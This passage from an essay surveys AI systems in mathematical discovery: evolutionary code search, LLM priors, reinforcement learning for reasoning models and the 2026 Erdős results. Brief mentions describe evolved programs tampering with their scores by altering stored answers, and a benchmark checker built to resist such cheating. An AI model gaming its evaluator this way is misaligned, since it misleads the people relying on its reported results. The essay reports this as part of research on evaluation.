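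AlphaEvolve used about a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch, a difference of about 10 bits. A better prior reduces the number of tries needed in proportion to how much more likely it makes a good program, but the whole drop can't be attributed to the prior because AlphaEvolve also has richer prompts and different tasks. When Novikov and colleagues varied only the language model, AlphaEvolve did better with better models.

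In one test, extra search made up for a weaker prior. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares a similar open-source system with AlphaEvolve on packing circles of different sizes into a square. With three commercial models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini), the system beat AlphaEvolve's published total radius of 2.93794 within its normal budget. With gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, it fell short at first but reached 2.93957 after 50 more rounds. That margin over AlphaEvolve is less than a tenth of a percent, and the smaller model might have failed altogether on another problem.

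### Evolution against repeated sampling

To test whether the evolution in these systems matters, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared a full evolutionary system with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, at a cost of $20 per problem. The evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, has dozens of settings. Independent sampling repeatedly asks the model for a program and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a few of those that ran, chosen at random, and generates another batch. It doesn't favour high-scoring programs until it picks the best one at the end.

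Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 of the 9 problems, and sequential sampling did so on 6. Four of the problems show the range:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
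| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| An uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

(The Heilbronn problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible.)

All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ends in January 2025. AlphaEvolve's results came out later, so the models can't have memorised them. But ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, and on the spheres all three methods ended far below AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. Gideoni and colleagues say that models tend to build an arrangement of spheres from nothing when they should extend a known one. On a problem like that, many short attempts may not replace one long series of improvements.

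Two changes outside the search loop mattered more than the choice of method. One was to the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as putting larger circles in the middle. ShinkaEvolve found its best published result in all three runs with the hints, and in one of three without them. These samples are tiny, but they show how a comparison between two systems can instead measure the difference between their prompts.

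The second change was to the problem itself. On the uncertainty inequality, all three methods had improved the best known value only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that a program could search a wider class of functions, which included better answers that the original version had excluded. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

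Gideoni and colleagues also tested the methods on a task with a noisy evaluator, in which the searches designed arrangements of several language model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. The searches scored each arrangement only three times and picked the one that seemed best. When they scored the winners ten times, the results dropped, because the search had partly favored arrangements that had scored well by luck. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer did better than any arrangement the searches found.

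These results are compatible with Novikov's remark about hill climbing, which described a weak model on a problem where each step was small. A strong model may bring to a single attempt the knowledge that FunSearch needed many rounds to assemble.

### How the prior narrows the search

Classical evolutionary algorithms change their candidates at random, as in Layzell's circuits, whereas a language model makes changes that it predicts will work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* that this makes exploration narrower than in classical evolution. They tested whether the models that produce the most varied candidates do best, as this argument would suggest.

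They ran the same simple evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities, finding equations that fit data, and bin packing. Each model had two runs per task, with 30 rounds of ten candidates per run, for a total of 72,000 candidates. They measured each candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier one.

Novelty did not predict how good the final result was. The rate at which a model beat its own previous best explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its ability to solve the task without search. This is partly true by construction, since a run that keeps improving will usually end with a better result. A less circular measure was how often a new candidate improved on the ones in its prompt. Models that made such improvements often ended with better results, and models that made large changes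 made them less often. Having a model that was poor at such improvements write some of the candidates worsened results on routes and bin packing, and less consistently on a third task.

Novel candidates did help when the rest of the population was already concentrated around good solutions, but they helped little when the search was scattered over many regions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong models work as local refiners, making many small improvements to solutions that already work.

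This is better evidence about reaching a high score than about surprising people. A slightly shorter route between 60 cities is a better answer, but nobody would call it a new idea. The study compared language models only with one another, so its claim that they explore less than classical evolution rests on reasoning about how they work. The claim is plausible, but a random change to a program usually breaks it, so in practice the narrower search may reach more programs that run.

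*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that, on a harder scientific task, 100 rounds of evolution alone raised the score only from 0.791 to 0.797. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of good ideas. They added a stage in which the system researches the topic before it writes code, and the results improved clearly. They also gave the system better tools for debugging and for editing several files at once, so the gain does not come from the ideas alone.

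### Models with a missing subject

If a model's knowledge of a field draws it towards the usual answers, removing that knowledge might help it find new ones. D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Value of Not Knowing*, using language models that knew about everything except one subject. They point to AlphaGo Zero, which found strategies it might have missed if it had learned from human games.

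They trained a small model of about a billion parameters from scratch, after filtering every text about the subject out of its training data. Doing the same for a 7-billion-parameter model would have been too expensive, so they took one already trained on unfiltered text and continued its training on filtered examples until it did badly on questions about the subject. The subjects were dental hygiene, vaccination, neuroevolution (which evolves neural networks) and backpropagation, the standard method of training them. The models wrote 32 ideas for each prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a mentor, then developed each idea into a concrete proposal, with instructions not to replace it with its own. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the ideas for novelty, usefulness and feasibility.

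For dental hygiene, the ordinary small model proposed ideas such as a Bluetooth toothbrush. The one trained without text about teeth cleaning proposed a "tongue stone", which the user pushes around the mouth with the tongue. Its ideas scored as significantly more novel but less feasible, and the mentor's help made them about as feasible as the ordinary model's. Telling the ordinary model to pretend it knew nothing worked much less well, and it sometimes explained what a toothbrush was instead of proposing an idea.

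The larger model's ideas were more novel on three of the four subjects after it had forgotten them. There was no gain on backpropagation, or for the small model on neuroevolution. D'Ambrosio and colleagues think those models were not capable enough to produce anything useful about such technical subjects, with or without the knowledge. The larger models also trained for longer than usual to forget, which may have changed their knowledge of more than one subject.

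Not knowing the usual answers could help a model find others. As a rough calculation, suppose the usual answers take up 99% of a model's probability, and removing them leaves everything else in proportion. Every other answer becomes 100 times as likely, which has the same effect as drawing 100 times as many samples. But if a program can evaluate answers quickly, one can draw the extra samples instead. Ignorance would be most valuable for open-ended questions where each trial takes a lot of time or resources, and those are also the questions where it is hardest to confirm that the ideas are good.

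Nobody built a tongue stone, and a language model did all the judging. Si and colleagues had found that ideas can lose an advantage in novelty once people carry them out. The experiment therefore supports the claim that knowledge of a subject narrows what a model proposes about it, but whether the wider range of proposals contains better discoveries remains untested.

Depth of search seems to have limited FunSearch, whose weak model needed a million tries. With stronger models, more elaborate search helped little on most of the problems that Gideoni and colleagues tested. Results were limited instead by the proposals and by the space of answers that people had allowed. Models already propose plenty of research ideas that look new, but evaluators are scarce. Lin similarly argues that novelty in systems like FunSearch comes from search guided by an evaluator, and that the method is weaker where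 people disagree about what counts as success. None of these experiments varied only the number of fields a model had read about, so the effect of breadth has not been tested in isolation. The closest experiment removed a single field, and the model then proposed more unusual things.

### Reading the winning programs

Anyone could in principle have listed the 512-point cap set, since it is one of finitely many subsets of 6,561 points. It is harder to say whether anyone could have listed the programs that tampered with their scores. A software tester would probably have listed wrong number types and degenerate answers beforehand, but might not have thought of a program that finds and alters the correct answer in memory.

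The ranking test gives an unusual result for the cap set. Mathematicians had no agreed view of how large cap sets can get, so a set slightly larger than 496 would not have seemed impossible. But the researchers had thought it unlikely that a simple language model would find one, or that a few lines of code could describe it. They had all the facts but lacked the computation to try a million short functions. Nobody has published the probability that Codey assigned to the winning function, so there is no equivalent of AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000.

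The result was easier to recognize as sound than a new idea in Go, because a computer can check all 22 million triples of points in the set within seconds, without waiting for the end of a game. People can also study the program to learn why it works. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the code by hand and found that the construction strongly resembled the Hill cap, a known cap set of 112 points that is the largest possible in six dimensions. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, said of the programs: "When I study them, I learn something." Schut and colleagues had to do far more work to extract AlphaZero's chess ideas, because those ideas lay in a network's activations.

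A readable program does not always explain its result. AlphaEvolve can evolve a program that constructs the answer directly, or one that searches for it. Novikov and colleagues suspect that the first kind works better for highly symmetric problems and the second for the rest. The matrix procedure with 48 multiplications came from an evolved search program. Anyone can verify the procedure with algebra, but reading the program shows only how it searched and doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough. Users can also ask a language model to score programs for simplicity, giving up some performance for an answer that people are more likely to understand.

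## Open mathematical problems: reinforcement learning on top of a broad prior

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep the search outside the language model, in a program that runs the model's proposals and saves the best ones. Many of the 2026 results on open mathematical problems came instead from *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Much of their search takes place in that text, where they try an approach, abandon it and try another.

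### How a reasoning model combines its sources

The prior comes from pretraining on text that includes textbooks and research papers from every branch of mathematics. Most of a pretrained model's attempts at a hard problem are wrong, but a few may be right.

Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as competition problems with a numerical answer or code that has to pass tests. The model writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and each one earns a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the simplest method, called policy gradient, training moves the network's weights in the direction

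Σ (R − b) · ∇ log π(token)

where π(token) is the probability the model gave to a token it wrote, b is the average reward of the batch, and the sum runs over every token in every solution. If 2 of 16 solutions are right, b is 0.125. Training then makes every token in the right solutions more likely, with a weight of 0.875, and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.125.

If all 16 solutions are wrong, the reward minus the baseline, R − b, is zero for each of them, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A method that the model tries once in 10,000 attempts appears in only about one in 600 batches of 16. This kind of training therefore needs a prior good enough for the model to succeed occasionally.

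In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16% to over 70%. During training, its answers also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and start again without being programmed to do so.

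Users can then add more search when they pose a problem, either by letting the model write for longer or by running many attempts and keeping one that passes a check. For mathematics the strictest check is Lean, a programming language for proofs. Its kernel, a small program, verifies each step, so a proof either passes or fails.

### Why tree search has been hard to use

AlphaGo's kind of search would avoid much of the waste in policy gradient. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, explains that policy gradient has to find which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, while tree search suggests a better action at every move, so the network can learn from each one.

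This search is hard to copy in a language model because an answer can have far more tokens than a game has moves. A game of Go takes about 150 moves. At 400 simulations per token, the number AlphaZero used per move in the chess tournament described earlier, an answer of 100,000 tokens would need 40 million simulations. Most would be wasted, since most tokens affect only the wording.

DeepSeek-AI tried searching over larger pieces of an answer, guided by a value model. The search space was still far bigger than a board game's, and limiting the number of branches made the search settle on mediocre answers. Training a good value model also proved very difficult. One could instead score a partial proof by having the model complete it many times, as AlphaGo's rollouts did with a board position, but on an open problem nearly every attempt fails, so nearly all partial proofs would score zero.

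Formal proofs are an exception. After each step, Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved, which makes a proof more like a game, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used tree search to find proofs in Lean.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős improved on this by rescaling the grid. Because 65 equals both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, a point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If the grid shrinks until that distance becomes 1, each such point has 16 neighbours at unit distance instead of 4.

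Some larger numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in even more ways, but they need a larger grid. The best rescaled grids have about n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed positive amount.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For some fixed δ greater than zero, there are infinitely many n for which n points in the plane can have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. OpenAI (2026) described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or given any machinery for searching through proof strategies. The company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems.

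Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). This version starts from the correspondence between grid points and the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. It replaces the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields. The integers of such a field form a grid in 2f dimensions, and f can be as large as one likes. The proof then projects the grid points within a fixed bound onto a plane.

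The resulting set has at most A^f points and at least B^f / 2 unit distances, where A and B don't depend on f. As f grows, the exponent therefore approaches log B / log A, which exceeds 1 if B > A.

For B to be large enough, the field must contain many numbers whose complex coordinates all have size exactly 1. One can build these numbers by choosing among the factors of a suitable ordinary prime, which splits into f pairs of factors in the field. With k + 1 choices for each pair, there are (k + 1)^f combinations. Not every combination yields a usable number, but this reduces the count by at most a factor of r^(2f), where r does not depend on f, so a large enough k makes up for it. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s shows that fields with a fixed r and unlimited f exist.

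In this short version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38. The formula guarantees more unit distances than a square grid only once the number of points has about 10^37 digits, so a computer search that improved arrangements of points, as AlphaEvolve did with spheres, could not have found the construction. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton and one of the nine, has since raised the excess to 0.014.

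### Where the idea came from

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explains in the same paper why people had missed the construction. A mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, think it worthwhile to generalise his grid to other number fields, and know enough class field theory (the part of number theory that supplies the towers of fields) to see that existing theorems could complete the argument. Together, four ordinary requirements like these can exclude nearly everybody. If, for illustration, one expert in ten met each condition independently, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

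Sawin describes a more specific obstacle. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take more and more of its integers. Every field then gives the same bound as the Gaussian integers, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters or that a sequence of fields would do better. The model's construction instead fixes the limit on the size of the integers and lets the field grow.

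Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample of this kind. He thought of using fields of increasing degree but found the idea "very scary", because such constructions often fail and are hard to reason about. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can work on such constructions for longer without getting overwhelmed.

The ingredients of the model's proof were not new. Number theorists had already used towers of fields to pack spheres and build codes. The trick for producing many numbers of size 1 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for another purpose. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the expertise of the nine would have found a counterexample if it had spent as long looking for one as the nine spent on the model's proof. She adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

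The link between number theory and geometry was therefore much more surprising than the length of the argument. The model's proof ran to 18 pages, and the mathematicians' version takes only a few. But the link was less remote than it may seem, because Erdős's own grid already depended on number theory. Knowledge of class field theory mattered, and so did spending effort on a direction that experts considered unpromising. Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, reports that the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples and tried a vast number of ideas before it reached the crucial one, which it then pursued methodically.

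The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure how hard a proof is. Suppose an expert gets a hint of k bits and then needs time t to reconstruct the proof. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^k possible hints, so Gowers starts from 2^k + t as a rough measure. This is close to Levin's Kt, with an expert in place of the computer. "Look for a counterexample" would be a one-bit hint if the conjecture seemed equally likely to be true or false. For someone who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, it would be a 4.3-bit hint.

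Gowers thinks the complete set of hints for the unit distance problem is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 proof of a related conjecture about distinct distances would have needed a much longer set. At first he thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky.

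### The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark

Successes announced by a company don't show how often its models fail. To measure that for the research organisation Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, ran five models on the same 68 open conjectures under the same conditions. Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems, taking only those whose solution by a person would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

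Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it had computer algebra software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate checker, designed to withstand cheating, compared the submitted statement with a trusted copy and ran the proof through the Lean kernel again. Changes a model made in its own workspace could not affect the verdict, which prevents the kind of tampering found in FunSearch's programs.

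In results Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's prices were not yet public during the test, so its attempts ran with almost twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore later excluded a third solution, which had cost $405.

They then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varied settings, which brought the total to five.

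| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74: graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1: sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548: trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates of graphs that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

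The additional attempts solved three more problems, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Another 56 conjectures got two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded. If those attempts all had the same chance of success, it was probably below 2%. Astra solved two of the problems every time and three some of the time. Repetition helped with those three, which took only a few tries. For the rest, the chance of success per attempt may be so low that only a better model would make a practical difference.

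After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. Those for problem 126 show that the sums of pairs from n numbers have, in total, at least about n^(1/8), n^(1/3) or n^(1/2) different prime factors, depending on the argument.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is a good example of a surprise that doesn't involve a link between distant ideas. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points.

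Astra's proof looks at all n! orderings of the points and marks, in each ordering, every later point that is joined to the first one. A point with d neighbours comes first in (n − 1)! orderings and contributes d marks to each. Adding up over all points counts each line twice, so a graph with m lines gets 2m · (n − 1)! marks in total. An argument that builds up the tree step by step then shows that the number of marks is at most

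C + (k − 2) · n!

where C counts the marks for which the points up to the marked one already contain the tree, starting from the first point. If the graph does not contain the tree, C is zero, and dividing by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n. A graph with more lines than that must therefore contain the tree.

Counting one thing in two ways is a standard tool in this field, and Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". People missed it for over sixty years although they had the facts and the method, and they probably lacked only the particular quantity to count. Neither great length nor a link between distant fields explains the delay. The proof, although short, also weakens Gowers's first source of comfort, because it proves a well-known conjecture rather than giving a lucky counterexample.

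### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the collection. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover roughly 6% of those it tried. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples. Most prove or disprove a general statement by argument, the kind of result Gowers had found more worrying.

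The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000, close to the Erdős benchmark's budget. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through this release. If the cost estimate is right, the newer model's lead over Astra comes mostly from better proposals, though OpenAI's average covers only the results it chose to publish.

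The state of verification varies a great deal:

- About 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems, apart from a few individual checks.
- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces this to a sign error in one paper, which also invalidated a construction in the two papers that depended on it. OpenAI repaired 14 others.
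- An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.
- OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat that as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results.

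SiliconANGLE (2026), writing about ten earlier results from August, points out that Lean removes the need to trust the model, but that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Lean's kernel is an evaluator, in the earlier sense, that almost never accepts a bad proof, but if the problem is mistranslated, it will accept a correct proof of something else. In a search over thousands of problems, even a small share of such mistakes could produce a noticeable number of false successes.

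The most thoroughly checked major claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Earlier work had ruled out zeros only in a region beside the line with real part 1, and that region narrows as the imaginary part grows. Others have rerun the paper's Lean proof, and the formal statement is nine lines long, which leaves little room for error in translating the claim into Lean.

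The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, calls it "a very strong intermediate result" and says nobody had expected a proof that did not also settle the Riemann hypothesis. The paper introduces a new sieve and presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The length and difficulty of the argument seem to matter more in this proof than any link to a distant field. OpenAI says it did not use its standard procedure for this result, so the three-hour average can't be used to estimate how much search went into it.

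Another manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. David Hilbert asked the corresponding question about whole numbers in 1900. The manuscript relies on two other new results from the same release, neither yet confirmed, and the withdrawn papers show how an error in one result can spread to others that depend on it.

Some of the caution comes from an episode a year earlier. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, did not know about. Broad knowledge also helps with finding such papers, but the solutions were new only to people who had missed them, which in Boden's terms makes them new to a person but not to history.

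### Silver and Sutton on experience

Before any of these results, David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data would soon stop driving progress. Human writing doesn't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, because they lie beyond what people understand. An agent that learned to reason by imitating people 1,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in theological terms, and one that imitated people 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. To get further, either agent would have had to make predictions, act and observe the results.

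They also object to rewards based on people's judgement of an action before anyone has tried it. A rater who fails to recognize a good idea will score it badly, so the agent can't learn ideas better than the rater's own.

Their main mathematical example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by interacting with Lean. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver describes self-play as a long series of "micro discoveries", in which the system adopts each small improvement it finds and, after millions of steps, reaches ideas that people never had.

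AlphaGo Zero supports the claim that experience can go beyond human knowledge in a game. The claim that human data cannot do so has less support. The unit distance proof combined existing results in a new way, so a model that knew only what people had written could still prove a new theorem. Reinforcement learning may have supplied the persistence and the habit of checking. The pretrained model may also have been able to produce the proof on rare occasions already, and training may have made it do so more often.

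### Sharpening or new methods

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their measure was the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p, this is the formula from the bicycle lock:

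pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and a harder one with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.001. With one attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the pretrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model has a 23% chance of solving the harder one.

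Yue and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the pretrained ones overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. In one comparison, on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition with 1,024 attempts each, both versions solved 19 problems, the pretrained model alone solved 4, the trained model alone solved none, and neither solved the other 7. The pretrained model also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions.

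Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one 64% of the time. Some of the pretrained model's successes could therefore be luck. The researchers read solutions to some of the hardest problems and mostly found valid reasoning, which makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

"Beyond the base model" is also an imprecise phrase, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. The pretrained model could in principle write out the unit distance proof by chance. In practice, it matters whether reinforcement learning raises that probability from a level at which no feasible amount of sampling would produce the proof. A change from one in a billion to one in a hundred would formally count as sharpening, but it would decide whether anyone ever saw the proof.

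Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA suspected that the earlier training had been too short and too narrow, and they reported a contrary result in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy, much as a similar penalty kept Diplomacy agents close to human play, but they periodically reset the reference so that the model could keep changing.

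Accuracy on logic puzzles rose by about 55 percentage points, compared with about 15 on mathematics. On some types of puzzle, the trained model solved every problem, though the starting model had failed on every attempt. Gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. Reinforcement learning can therefore take a small model well past what it could reach by sampling. But the puzzles were new only to that model, and a larger pretrained model might have solved them without this training.

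*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at whether reinforcement learning helps models use new methods. Its 40 problem generators produce training problems and three kinds of test, based on Boden's three types of creativity. The tests require a harder version of the same skill, a combination of two skills learned separately, or an unfamiliar method in place of the usual one. Reinforcement learning helped a lot with harder versions, much less with combinations, and hardly at all when the model needed a different method.

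The second study, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), introduced a set of programming tasks called DELTA. The starting model failed every one of many attempts at some families of these tasks. Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, as the policy-gradient formula predicts. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. After a long period close to zero, the model's success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

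Partial credit rewarded each correct piece of a method, so the model could find the method one piece at a time. It could then apply what it had learned to related tasks and to some recombinations, but it remained weak on tasks that needed a fundamentally different approach.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes good answers more frequent. Long training, or training with partial credit, can teach a model to do things it never managed before. None of the four studies found a method new to people, because all of them used problems that people had already solved or could solve easily. Extending the test to the unit distance problem would require giving that problem to the same model before and after its reinforcement learning, with the same budget, and only OpenAI has that model.

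### Listing, ranking and recognising the proofs

Every Lean proof is a string of symbols that obeys fixed rules, so the domain is closed in the same literal sense as Go, and the listing test is trivial. A list of approaches would be more useful. For the unit distance problem, a list of ways to disprove the conjecture would probably have included number fields of increasing degree, since Tsimerman had already thought of the idea.

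The experts do much worse on the ranking test. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Bloom's case is rarer because he left a record beforehand. On 16 April 2026 he listed the problem among his top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that the hard ones were not trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, and was surprised when one was resolved just over a month later.

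Recognizing a new result now involves two separate tasks, checking that it is correct and understanding it. Mathematicians could do both with the unit distance proof. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, says he was soon convinced, and the nine mathematicians could explain the construction, simplify it and say why it might not extend to the related problem of distinct distances. Victor Wang, another of the nine, says the checking went smoothly partly because the argument fits into a few pages.

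The Lean proofs let people know that a result is true long before they know why. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of Astra's five, and he says it will take some time to understand how it relates to the substantial existing work on the problem. The October release added hundreds of manuscripts to the backlog of proofs that mathematicians have yet to understand. Wood warned in May that it would often be easier for AI to convince people it had a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians were not prepared enough for this.
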